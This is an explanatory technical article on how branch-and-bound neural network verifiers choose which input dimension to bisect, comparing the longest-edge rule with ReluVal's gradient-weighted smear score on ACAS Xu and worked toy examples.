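# Choosing which input dimension to bisect when verifying neural networks

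## What does a verifier decide when it cuts an input box?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given region. For example, a collision-avoidance network might be required to keep its score for "no manoeuvre needed" under a fixed number whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing a sample of them cannot prove that the requirement holds. A verifier is a program that analyses the whole region by calculation. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input on which the requirement fails.

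Some verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound on the network's output across an input region. If the bound is too low to prove the requirement, the verifier halves the region along one input variable, computes a new bound for each half, and keeps halving wherever the bound is still too low. At each cut it must choose which variable to cut along, so a network with five inputs offers five choices. A bad choice can make the proof take ten times as many steps or never finish, but it cannot make a false requirement look true.

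### The problem in standard form

The networks here are ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The only nonlinearity is the bend at zero. A neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise, so a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

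The input region is a box, meaning that each coordinate lies between a lower and an upper limit. The width of a coordinate is its upper limit minus its lower limit. The property to verify is a statement about the network's output. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) converts many kinds of property to one form by adding layers to the network, so that the extended network has a single output f(x) and the property holds exactly when f(x) is at least a threshold c throughout the box. The paper sets c to zero, but any constant works. For example, "the score is at most 1500" becomes "minus the score is at least −1500", which takes one extra output neuron with weight −1. "At least one of these inequalities holds" becomes a maximum, which ReLU neurons can compute. The conversion doesn't make verification easier, but it reduces every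 case to whether the minimum of f over the box is at least c.

### A floor made of straight lines

Finding the exact minimum means solving the same NP-complete problem, but a verifier can often use a lower bound instead. A lower bound is a number proved to be no greater than f anywhere in the box. If it is at least c, the property holds on the box.

The cheap way to get a lower bound is a relaxation, which replaces each neuron's bent function with straight lines above and below it. Suppose that the number z going into a neuron always lies between l and u while the input stays in the box. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes z through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the neuron already follows a straight line, and the relaxation costs nothing. The trouble comes when l is negative and u positive, because then the bend lies inside the range. Such a neuron is unstable.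 For it, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier, give the usual pair of lines:

- above, u·(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the bent function;
- below, α·z, where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1.

With lines in place of bends, the program works backwards from the output to the inputs, substituting as it goes. A neuron that enters with a positive weight gets its lower line and a neuron with a negative weight gets its upper line, because a lower bound on f has to allow for the worst case of each. At the input layer this leaves a linear function:

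f(x) ≥ a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + an·xn + b for every x in the box.

A linear function reaches its minimum over a box when each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit, so no search is needed. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as one backward gradient pass through the network. The same procedure can compute the ranges from l to u by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output.

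The lower bound is fast to compute but can be loose. Its looseness is the difference between the true minimum of f on the box and the bound. If every neuron is stable, the linear function equals f and the looseness is zero. The upper and lower lines of an unstable neuron both introduce error. At z = 0 the neuron's true output is 0, but the upper line is at −l·u/(u − l), which is 0.5 for a range of [−1, 1]. The lower line's error reaches (1 − α)·u at the right end of the range and α·|l| at the left end. Later weights multiply these errors, the errors of different neurons add up, and the resulting wider ranges make more neurons unstable in later layers.

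### What a smaller box buys

A smaller box usually shrinks the neurons' ranges. If a neuron's range goes from [−1, 1] to [−½, ½], the height of the upper line at the bend drops from ½ to ¼. If the new range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron becomes stable and its error vanishes. To plot the effect on two networks, Bunel and colleagues centred a domain on the point where the output is smallest, shrank it repeatedly, and recomputed the lower bound each time. The bound was tighter when they rebuilt the lines from fresh neuron ranges than when they kept the old lines and changed only the input limits, and the difference was larger on the deeper network. A good part of the benefit of a cut therefore comes from narrowing the neurons' ranges.

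The benefit of a cut also depends on which input it splits. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) works through a toy steering network with two inputs, a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, its output is the first minus the second, and the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20. The paper first bounds the output with plain interval arithmetic. The hidden neurons range over [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the computed output range is [0, 22], which goes above the limit of 20. No input produces 22, because 2x + 3y reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5, while x + y falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. Interval arithmetic cannot detect this because it keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, which makes it cruder than a linear bound.

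One bisection, a cut of the box at the midpoint of one coordinate, tightens the range to [2, 20] and proves the property. That range comes from cutting the angle at 3. On the same arithmetic, a cut of the distance at 5 gives [1, 21], and the property stays unproved after the same amount of work. (Both neurons are always active here, so a linear bound needs no cut: the output is x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16].)

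### The loop and its tree

The verifier uses these bounds in a loop. In Li and colleagues' version, it keeps a stack of boxes that still need a proof, starting with only the original box.

1. Take a box off the stack and compute a lower bound for f on it.
2. If the bound reaches c, discard the box, because the property holds there.
3. Otherwise bisect the box in some coordinate and put both halves on the stack.

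The two halves, or subdomains, together cover the box they came from, so an empty stack proves the property for the whole original box. Practical verifiers process boxes in batches, and Li and colleagues mention tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. The verifier also looks for counterexamples before and during the loop, typically by gradient descent on f from many starting points. One input with f(x) below c ends the search. If time runs out while boxes remain on the stack, the verifier returns "unknown".

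Wang and colleagues proved that repeated bisection narrows the computed output range to any desired precision in finitely many steps. This holds because a network of finite depth is Lipschitz continuous, so the width of the computed range is at most a constant times the width of the box. The loop therefore ends with a proof of any property that holds with some margin, provided that the boxes shrink in every coordinate that contributes to the looseness of the range. The guarantee does not cover a rule that never cuts such a coordinate.

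The search tree records every box the verifier examined. Each node is a box, the root is the original box, and a node's two children are the halves the verifier cut it into. Every cut adds two nodes, so a search with k cuts examines 2k + 1 boxes. If the verifier can only complete its proof on boxes that result from 20 successive cuts, the tree has about two million nodes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the same exponential growth and explains that verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to limit it.

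Node counts are the natural way to compare cutting rules because they do not depend on the speed of the computer, but the comparison is fair only when the bounding method stays the same. In tests by Bunel and colleagues, one verifier averaged 1.5 milliseconds per node and another about two seconds, and the slower bounds were worth the extra time because they required far fewer nodes.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test

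Most of the evidence on cutting rules comes from a single family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, the version of an airborne collision avoidance system meant for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu issues horizontal turn advisories. Its developers first built it as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues recount that a set of 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes can replace the table.

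The table depends on seven quantities. The developers fixed five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. The other five quantities are the inputs of every network. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

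Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks that respond to a continuum of inputs. They wrote ten properties instead. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system, called the ownship. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500, so in standard form f is minus that score and c is −1500. The box looks like this:

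| Input | Meaning | Range in property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder, in feet | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading, in radians | −3.141592 to 3.141592 |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading, in radians | −3.141592 to 3.141592 |
| v_own | speed of the ownship, in feet per second | 1,145 to 1,200 |
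| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | 0 to 60 |

Katz and colleagues state only the distance and speed limits that distinguish this scenario. The remaining limits in the table come from their property 7, which allows every angle and the full range of speeds.

Their own verifier, Reluplex, splits on neurons instead of cutting the input box, treating the case where a neuron is on and the case where it is off as separate problems. It proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks in 394,517 seconds altogether, about four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit of 116 seconds. Properties 1 to 4 run on all 45 networks, and the other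 six run on one network each. Comparing results across papers needs some care because the selection varies. Bunel and colleagues, for example, count 188 properties in their version of the data set.

Bisection is practical with five inputs because halving every coordinate once produces only 2^5 = 32 boxes. Halving every pixel once in a 28-by-28 image produces 2^784 boxes, too many for any computer to check. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) leaves ACAS Xu out of its experiments on the grounds that cutting the input is effective in low dimensions but intractable for images, where a verifier has to split on neurons.

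Bunel and colleagues give two other arguments for cutting the input. A cut changes only two input limits, so it can never create an impossible case, as fixing the state of a neuron can. Narrower inputs also tighten the ranges of neurons in every layer, whereas splitting on a neuron may not tighten the ranges in earlier layers. On ACAS Xu, where having only five inputs makes bisection feasible, they nevertheless found only a small difference between a verifier that always halved the widest input and a similar one that split on neurons in a fixed order. They attributed much more of the gap between their methods to a more careful choice of which input to cut.

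### A network small enough to bound by hand

A function of three inputs shows how such a choice plays out:

f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3

In the box, x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1] and x3 over [−5, 5], and the property is f ≥ −4. The network has one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons. Three of them compute ReLU(x1 + 1), ReLU(x2 + 1) and ReLU(x3 + 5). Their inputs are never negative inside the box, so they are always active and pass x1, x2 and x3 to the output neuron, which cancels the added constants. The fourth computes ReLU(x2) and is the only unstable neuron, because its input ranges over [−1, 1].

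We can find the true minimum by hand. The two terms in x2 add up to |x2|, since they give 2·x2 − x2 = x2 when x2 is positive and −x2 when it is negative. Their smallest value is 0, at x2 = 0. The smallest value of 3·x1 is −3 and that of 0.1·x3 is −0.5, so the true minimum is −3.5. The property therefore holds, with a margin of 0.5.

A verifier with a linear relaxation does not get that far at the root. ReLU(x2) has the positive weight 2, so only its lower line matters. Take the slope 0, which replaces ReLU(x2) with 0:

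f ≥ 3·x1 − x2 + 0.1·x3, with minimum −3 − 1 − 0.5 = −4.5, at x1 = −1, x2 = 1, x3 = −5.

Take the slope 1, which replaces ReLU(x2) with x2:

f ≥ 3·x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3, with minimum −3 − 1 − 0.5 = −4.5, at x1 = −1, x2 = −1, x3 = −5.

Either way the lower bound is −4.5 and the looseness is 1. The property needs −4, so it is true but unproved, and the verifier has to cut. (An optimised lower line of slope ½ would cancel the x2 terms and close the gap at the root, so the example assumes fixed lines of slope 0 or 1.)

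Suppose the verifier cuts x2 at 0. ReLU(x2) is 0 in the half where x2 is negative and equals x2 in the other half. The neuron is therefore stable in both halves, the linear function is exact, and each half has a lower bound of −3.5. The search ends after three boxes.

Now suppose the verifier cuts x1, also at 0. The half with positive x1 gets the bound 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and is finished. In the other half, the range of ReLU(x2) is still [−1, 1], the lower line is the same, and the box still contains the corner that minimizes the linear function, so the bound is still −4.5, the same as the root's. The verifier has again examined three boxes, but one is still open.

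More cuts in x1 make this worse. The lower bound on any box with uncut x2 and x3 is three times the lower limit of x1, minus 1.5, so every box that begins below x1 = −5/6 stays unproved however thin it gets. If the verifier keeps halving every open box in x1, one box is open after each of the first three rounds, then 2, 3, 6 and 11, and the number roughly doubles each round after that. The lowest bound among the open boxes stays at −4.5. A bisection that doesn't raise the lower bound on the boxes that stay open doubles the work without any gain. Each of the 11 boxes still needs the cut in x2 that would have finished the proof at the root, so the verifier has to make that cut 11 times instead of once.

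## Is it enough to cut the widest side?

The longest-edge rule takes the least computation of any way to choose a cut. It bisects the box along its widest coordinate, without using any information about the network. When two coordinates tie, the program needs a convention, such as taking the one with the lower index.

BaB, the plain verifier that Bunel and colleagues use as the baseline for their lookahead rule, halves the input with the largest range. ZoPE, a solver that finds the extreme values of a network's output, does the same (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022, *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*). The rule remains a standard reference point. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists it as the simplest heuristic for splitting inputs, one that takes little computation but ignores how the network depends on each input.

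Cutting the widest side needs no gradient or extra bound, only one subtraction per input and a comparison. It can also work well when the bounds are good. Kern and colleagues ran ZoPE, which uses this rule, on properties 1 to 4 of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, on a single processor thread with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. It settled 176 of the 180 instances in a total of 206 seconds. The verifier nnenum, which had the best ACAS Xu score in the 2021 verification competition, settled 175 in 1,048 seconds. The two programs also compute their bounds differently, so ZoPE's lead may not come from its cutting rule, but the result does show that a verifier can cut the widest side and still be competitive in speed.

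### Why every box eventually becomes small enough

The rule also guarantees that the search ends. Wang and colleagues proved a Lipschitz property, which implies that the looseness on a box is at most L·W, where W is the box's greatest width and L is a constant that depends on the network. If the property being verified holds with a margin m, the verifier can therefore finish every box whose widths are all at most m/L.

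The longest-edge rule eventually makes every side of a box as narrow as needed. Consider a box with n coordinates, the widest of which has width W. As long as some coordinate is wider than W/2, the rule cuts one of those coordinates, leaving it at most W/2 wide. This can happen only once per coordinate, so after at most n cuts on any path down the tree, every coordinate is at most W/2 wide. At most n more cuts bring them all to W/4 or less, and so on.

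The guarantee gives little idea of how many boxes the search must check. In the example network, f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3, the constant for plain interval arithmetic is the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3 + 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. The margin is 0.5, so a box is certain to pass once every side is at most about 0.082 wide. That takes seven halvings of x3, which starts at width 10, and five each of x1 and x2, which start at width 2. A full tree of that depth has 2^17 = 131,072 boxes in its bottom row, far more than the search on this example has to check.

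With many inputs the exponent dominates, and a formula in the paper on ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built, is misleading. They divide each of the d input ranges into N equal parts and state that the excess width of the computed output range is then at most 2L·W/N, citing a theorem from the interval-analysis textbook by Moore, Kearfott and Cloud. But the refinement they print is a union of only N boxes, the i-th of which combines the i-th part of every range, so it covers only the diagonal of the original box.

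For the function x − y on the unit square with N = 2, the formula covers only the lower-left and upper-right quarters, so it gives a range of −½ to ½. The true range is −1 to 1. The output −1 occurs at x = 0, y = 1, in the upper-left quarter, which the formula leaves out.

The stated bound is correct if the union runs over all N^d combinations. Each small box then has a computed range at most L·W/N wide, which contains at least one true network output. The union can therefore overshoot the true range by at most L·W/N at each end, which accounts for the factor of 2. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, making the error bound ten times smaller takes 10^5 = 100,000 boxes, rather than the ten given by the printed formula. This mistake doesn't make ReluVal unsound, because the program bisects one coordinate at a time and the two halves always cover their parent.

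A verifier rarely needs the full grid because it discards boxes along the way. How many it can discard early depends on which coordinates it cuts first, and the guarantee does not cover that.

### Up to 25 boxes for a three-box proof

On the example network, the longest-edge rule first cuts x3 at 0, because x3 has width 10 while x1 and x2 each have width 2. On the half where x3 is positive, the lower bound is −3 − 1 + 0 = −4, which just meets the threshold, so that half is verified. On the other half, the bound is still −4.5, as at the root.

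Its x3 is still 5 wide, so the rule cuts x3 again, and then a third time at width 2.5. This leaves four open boxes, each 1.25 wide in x3, with lower bounds of −4.5, −4.375, −4.25 and −4.125. The verifier has now examined nine boxes, and the bound on every open one is still loose by exactly 1, as it was at the root. The cuts raised some of the bounds only because they confined x3 to larger values, where f is larger. They did not affect the unstable neuron, which depends only on x2.

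Now x1 and x2 are the widest, at 2 each. If ties go to x2, one cut closes each of the four boxes, which adds eight nodes for a total of 17. If ties go to x1, each box is first cut in x1, which closes the half with positive x1 but leaves the other half with the same bound as before, so that half still needs a cut in x2. Each box then adds four nodes instead of two, for a total of 25. Cutting x2 at the root would have ended the search after three nodes.

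The choice of x3 was an accident of measurement. Suppose that x3 is a length in metres and somebody records it in units of ten metres. Its range becomes [−0.5, 0.5], its weight becomes 1 instead of 0.1, and the function is the same. So is every bound the verifier computes on corresponding boxes. But the width of x3 is now 1, the rule leaves it alone, and the proof takes 5 nodes with ties going to x1, or 3 with ties going to x2. Units in the other direction make matters worse:

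| Units | Widths of x1, x2, x3 | Nodes, ties to x1 | Nodes, ties to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| as given | 2, 2, 10 | 25 | 17 |
| x3 in units ten times larger | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| x3 in units ten times smaller | 2, 2, 100 | 193 | 129 |
| x2 in units ten times smaller | 2, 20, 10 | 3 | 3 |

In the third row, the rule cuts x3 six levels deep, leaving 32 open boxes that all still need the same cut in x2. In the last row, it makes the best cut immediately, but only because x2 has the widest numerical range.

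Researchers in global optimisation met the same problem decades ago, in methods that bound a function over boxes and cut the boxes in a similar way. In *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, Ratz and Csendes (1995) give the example of the product x1·x2·x3, with x1 in [0, 1], x2 in [−10, 20] and x3 in [1000, 2000]. Its computed range is [−20000, 40000]. The width rule cuts x3, which has width 1000, compared with 30 for x2 and 1 for x1. The range shrinks to [−15000, 30000] on one half but stays at [−20000, 40000] on the other.

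A rule that weights width by the gradient cuts x2 at 5 instead, which gives output bounds of [−20000, 10000] and [0, 40000]. If the search for the minimum has already found a point with value −10000, it can discard the second half, but it could discard neither half from the width rule. If x3 were measured in thousands, its width would be 1 and the width rule would also choose x2.

Ratz and Csendes also test a relative width, which divides the width of a coordinate by the smallest absolute value in its range. That gives x3 a score of 1000/1000 = 1 and leads to the better cut. But when a range contains zero, the division is impossible, so the rule uses the plain width, which depends on the units. For example, in property 1 of ACAS Xu, the intruder's speed runs from 0 to 60 feet per second, so it would score 60, while the distance, which covers almost 5,000 feet, would score less than 0.1.

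### Which side of an ACAS Xu box is the longest?

The five inputs of ACAS Xu mix feet, radians and feet per second, so the question of units is not academic. The files that hold the networks also hold a mean and a range for each input, and the network receives each quantity after subtraction of the mean and division by the range. The box of property 1 looks very different on the two scales:

| Input | Width in physical units | Divisor | Width after scaling |
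|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance | 4,812 feet | 60,261 | 0.080 |
| θ, angle to the intruder | 6.283 radians | 6.283 | 1 |
| ψ, heading of the intruder | 6.283 radians | 6.283 | 1 |
| v_own, speed of the ownship | 55 feet per second | 1,100 | 0.050 |
| v_int, speed of the intruder | 60 feet per second | 1,200 | 0.050 |

When inputs are in physical units, the longest-edge rule cuts the distance seven times before it cuts any other input. Along any path down the tree, it cuts the distance ten times and each speed four times before it cuts an angle. If no bound succeeds earlier, the region is then split into 2^18 = 262,144 boxes, each of which still includes every direction from which an intruder can approach and every direction in which it can fly.

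On the scaled inputs the order reverses. The first eight cuts on every path are to the two angles, four each. The distance is first cut only after that, and the speeds even later.

Scaling each input by its range is a sensible default, because the longest side is then the one that covers the largest share of what the network was built for. In property 1, the angles cover their whole range, while the speeds cover about a twentieth of theirs. But the scale comes from the preparation of the training data, and nobody chose it with the property or the bound in mind. Results for the longest-edge rule on ACAS Xu therefore depend on this normalisation, and someone who repeats the measurement on the physical inputs is testing a different rule.

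Putting the inputs on a common scale doesn't fix the rule either. Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, constructed a test function of two inputs, both with width 2, in which x1 enters through the same form of expression as x2 but with a tenth of the weight. After ten steps the width rule had not eliminated any of the box, because it made half its cuts along x1, which had little effect on the function. Rules that weight the width by the gradient had removed the most volume by that point.

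The gap varied on other functions. Ratz and Csendes counted the boxes left on two standard test problems. On Branin's function, the width rule left 14 boxes after 50 steps and the best gradient-weighted rule left 13. On the six-hump camel-back function, the counts after 500 steps were 94 and 31. Both functions are smooth formulas in two variables, so the ratios don't transfer to neural networks, but the results suggest that width is a fair guide when the inputs matter about equally and a poor one otherwise.

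### Can a rule starve a coordinate?

The longest-edge rule wastes cuts, but it never stops cutting any coordinate for good. Rules that use information about the network don't automatically guarantee this. In the example network, the slopes have sizes of at most 3, 1 and 0.1, so a rule that cuts the input with the steepest gradient and ignores width would cut x1 every time. Cutting only x1 never raises the lowest bound, so the search would not end.

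Csendes and Ratz call a rule balanced if, along every infinite sequence of nested boxes the search can produce, it cuts each coordinate that starts with nonzero width infinitely often. They prove that the boxes in the search shrink to points if and only if the rule is balanced. The width rule and the relative-width rule are both balanced. The width rule may make many cuts before it reaches a narrow coordinate, such as an angle in ACAS Xu measured in physical units, but the delay is finite because each cut elsewhere halves the width of another coordinate.

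Gradient-weighted rules have a slightly weaker guarantee. Either the rule keeps cutting every coordinate, or the search converges to a box with some remaining width on which the function is constant at its global minimum. Suppose the rule stops cutting some coordinate, so that its width stays fixed. The scores of the coordinates it keeps cutting fall towards zero along with their widths. The rule can keep skipping the neglected coordinate only if that coordinate's score also falls to zero, which at a fixed width means that its gradient vanishes. The function is then flat in that direction, so a cut there would gain nothing. This is why a score has to include the width. ReluVal multiplies the gradient by the width, which is enough to stop the endless cutting of x1.

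The 1997 proof by Csendes and Ratz does not cover ReLU networks, because it assumes a continuously differentiable function and a ReLU network's gradient jumps at every bend. The argument still seems to hold for a score that multiplies the width by the largest possible size of the gradient, since it requires only valid limits on the slope that stay bounded as the box shrinks. A backward pass through the network can supply those limits.

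The other difference helps the verifier. Csendes and Ratz want boxes that shrink to points because they are looking for where the minimum is, but a verifier only needs its lower bound to reach the threshold. A rule that cuts only x2 is as unbalanced as one that cuts only x1, yet it proves the example property in three boxes, because the linear bound already handles x1 and x3 exactly at any width. A verifier can safely leave a coordinate uncut if that coordinate adds nothing to the looseness of the bound, but it can't identify such coordinates from their widths.

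## How does weighting width by gradient work, and what did ReluVal gain?

An input can have a wide range while the output hardly responds to it. The smear score accounts for the response by multiplying the width by the slope:

score of xj = (greatest size of the slope of f in xj anywhere in the box) × (width of xj)

The smear rule bisects the input coordinate with the highest score. The score for xj is an upper bound on how much f can change when xj moves from one end of its interval to the other and the other inputs stay fixed.

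In the example network, f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3, the slope in x1 is 3 everywhere and the width is 2, so the score is 6. The slope in x3 is 0.1 and the width is 10, so the score is 1. The slope in x2 is −1 on the negative side and 1 on the positive side, so its largest absolute value is 1, and with a width of 2 the score is 2. The true effect of x2 is smaller than its score, because f falls by 1 and then rises by 1 as x2 crosses its range.

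The score comes from equation-solving software. Kearfott and Novoa (1990), in *INTBIS, a Portable Interval Newton/Bisection Package*, describe a program that finds every root of a system of equations inside a box. It narrows the box with an interval version of Newton's method and bisects a coordinate when the narrowing makes too little progress. The program bisects the coordinate with the highest score, which they describe as roughly the one in which the functions change fastest. They present this scheme as more efficient than the one in Kearfott's earlier code. Wang and colleagues cite this work as a source for the score in ReluVal.

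A system has several functions, so each coordinate's score has to combine several slopes. In a later paper, Kearfott multiplies each coordinate's width by the steepest slope that any of the functions can have in that coordinate, and reports that this works better than cutting the coordinate with the greatest unscaled width. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues takes the maximum over the inputs instead, so it gives one number per output, but choosing which input to cut requires one number per input. With a single output f, this error is harmless because the input that attains the maximum is the one to cut.

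### Units no longer matter

Kearfott and Novoa remark that choosing by this score "introduces an implicit scaling". Measuring an input in units k times larger divides its width by k and multiplies the slope of f in that input by k, so their product stays the same. The score of x3 in the example is therefore 1 in any units. The smear rule needs the same number of boxes on this example whatever the units, while the longest-edge rule needed between 3 and 193, depending on the units.

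For ACAS Xu, weighting width by gradient picks the same dimension whether the box is measured in feet and radians or on the scaled inputs. The widths still affect the choice. In property 1, each of the two angles spans its whole scaled range of 1, while the distance spans 0.080 and each speed spans 0.050. The distance is therefore cut first only if the output can be more than 12.5 times as sensitive to it as to either angle, measured on the scaled inputs. For a speed, the factor must be more than 20.

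### How ReluVal gets limits on the slope

The score depends on the largest slope anywhere in the box, so the gradient at one point is not enough. ReluVal bounds the gradient over the whole box with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

On the way forward, ReluVal keeps a symbolic interval for every neuron. This is a pair of linear expressions in the inputs, one below and one above the neuron's value. To move through a layer of weights, it multiplies and adds the expressions, swapping lower and upper wherever a weight is negative. At each ReLU it also stores a mask, which holds the slopes that the ReLU can have on this box. There are three cases:

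- If the upper expression never exceeds 0 on the box, the neuron is off. Both expressions become 0 and the mask is [0, 0].
- If the lower expression never falls below 0, the neuron is on. ReluVal keeps both expressions and the mask is [1, 1].
- Otherwise the neuron is unstable and the mask is [0, 1]. The lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression survives if it never falls below 0 on the box, and otherwise ReluVal replaces it with its greatest value, which is a constant.

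The constant is a cruder upper bound than a sloping line. For a neuron that ranges over [−1, 1], the constant is 1 across the whole range, while the line joining the two ends rises from 0 to 1. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals cut the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes ReluVal's successor, Neurify, which uses sloping lines for unstable neurons. Neurify's developers report that it removes 59.64% more error than ReluVal's method.

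After the forward pass, ReluVal compares the output range with the property. If the range is too wide for a proof, ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of the box and stops if the output violates the property. Otherwise, it must bisect the box, so it begins the backward pass.

The backward pass starts from the output layer's weights, which are the slopes of the output with respect to the last hidden neurons. Using interval arithmetic, ReluVal multiplies each slope by its neuron's mask, carries the result back through the layer's weights, and repeats this for every hidden layer. A mask of [1, 1] leaves a slope unchanged, and a mask of [0, 0] sets it to zero. A mask of [0, 1] extends the slope's interval to include zero, so [2, 2] becomes [0, 2] and [−3, −1] becomes [−3, 0]. At the input layer, this gives one gradient interval per input, containing every slope that f has with respect to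 that input anywhere in the box. The masks are already in memory from the forward pass, so the only extra computation is one pass back through the weights.

In the example, the three neurons that are always on have output weights 3, −1 and 0.1, and the unstable neuron ReLU(x2) has output weight 2. Applying the masks gives slopes of [3, 3], [−1, −1], [0.1, 0.1] and [0, 2]. The second and fourth neurons both depend on x2, so the gradient interval for x2 is [−1, −1] + [0, 2] = [−1, 1]. The intervals for x1 and x3 are [3, 3] and [0.1, 0.1].

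These intervals are exact, but in general they are too wide because the arithmetic treats the masks as independent. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1. Both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1], so the backward pass adds [0, 1] to [0, 1] and gets [0, 2]. It doesn't account for exactly one neuron being on at any nonzero x. The score of x is therefore twice as high as it should be.

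In a network with 300 neurons, the inflation can differ between input dimensions and change their ranking. Large boxes have the most unstable neurons, so the scores are least reliable near the root of the tree, where a bad cut also adds the most work.

### Seven boxes on the example network

The property is f ≥ −4, and ReluVal's own lower bound at the root is −4.5, because it replaces ReLU(x2) from below with 0. The scores then lead to this search:

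| Range of x1 in the box to cut | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 | Cut | Lower bounds of the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 6 | 2 | 1 | x1 | −4.5 and −1.5 |
| [−1, −0] | 3 | 2 | 1 | x1 | −4.5 and −3 |
| [−1, −0.5] | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | x2 | −3.5 and −3.5 |

Three cuts make seven boxes. The longest-edge rule in the original units needed 17 or 25, and a cut in x2 at the root would have needed only three. The two cuts in x1 left the bound of the box that stayed open at −4.5. The rule made those cuts because its score measures how far the output moves, not how loose the bound is.

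These wasted cuts added little work, because each one raised the bound on the upper half by half the score of x1. That was enough to verify the upper half, so only one box stayed open. The longest-edge rule's early cuts in x3 had left four boxes open.

The waste grows slowly with the weight of x1 in this example. If that weight is 48 instead of 3 and the threshold drops to −49, the margin is still 0.5 and the scores at the root are 96, 2 and 1. The rule then cuts x1 six times before it cuts x2, and the tree has 15 boxes. Multiplying the weight by 16 adds only four cuts. In other networks, both halves may stay open after a cut in a steep coordinate, and the smear rule then doubles the work just as the longest-edge rule does.

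### A formula and an algorithm that disagree

The ReluVal paper's formula for the smear score uses the absolute value of the gradient. But its Algorithm 3, which is meant to choose the dimension to bisect, multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient interval without taking an absolute value. The two agree when the upper end is larger in absolute value than the lower end, and differ when increasing the input lowers the output.

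Flipping the sign of x1 in the example gives f = −3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3. The box is symmetric in x1, so the problem is equivalent to the original. The gradient interval of x1 becomes [−3, −3]. The formula still gives x1 a score of 6, but Algorithm 3 gives it −3 × 2 = −6, the lowest of the three scores, and so bisects x2 first. The proof then ends after three boxes. The mistake helps here only because of the sign chosen for x1.

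Algorithm 3's score can also make the search longer. Let f = 3·x1 + 3.5·ReLU(x2) − 3·x2 + 0.1·x3 on the same box, with the property f ≥ −4 as before. The true minimum is −3.5 and ReluVal's lower bound is −6.5, with all of the looseness due to x2. The gradient interval of x2 is [−3, 0.5]. The formula scores x2 at 3 × 2 = 6, the same as x1. If ties go to the lower index, the search cuts x1, then x2, and ends after five boxes. Algorithm 3 scores x2 at 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it cuts x1 on three successive levels before cutting x2. By then four boxes are open, and the search takes 17 boxes in total.

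The formula and Algorithm 3 can't both describe what the program does, unless the upper end in Algorithm 3 already stands for a bound on the absolute value, which the backward pass as printed doesn't compute. In their own implementation of ReluVal, Liu and colleagues use whichever end of the gradient interval is larger in absolute value. They use the same maximum for Neurify, which splits on unstable neurons. It multiplies the bound on the output's slope with respect to each neuron by that neuron's range and picks the neuron with the highest product. A smear rule based on the ReluVal paper should follow the formula.

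### Inputs that never need a cut

ReluVal also uses the gradient intervals to find inputs it can stop splitting. If an input's gradient interval lies entirely on one side of zero, f is monotone in that input on the box, so its minimum lies at one end of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two endpoints. A lower bound on f needs only one of them, the lower endpoint if the gradient is positive and the upper endpoint if it is negative.

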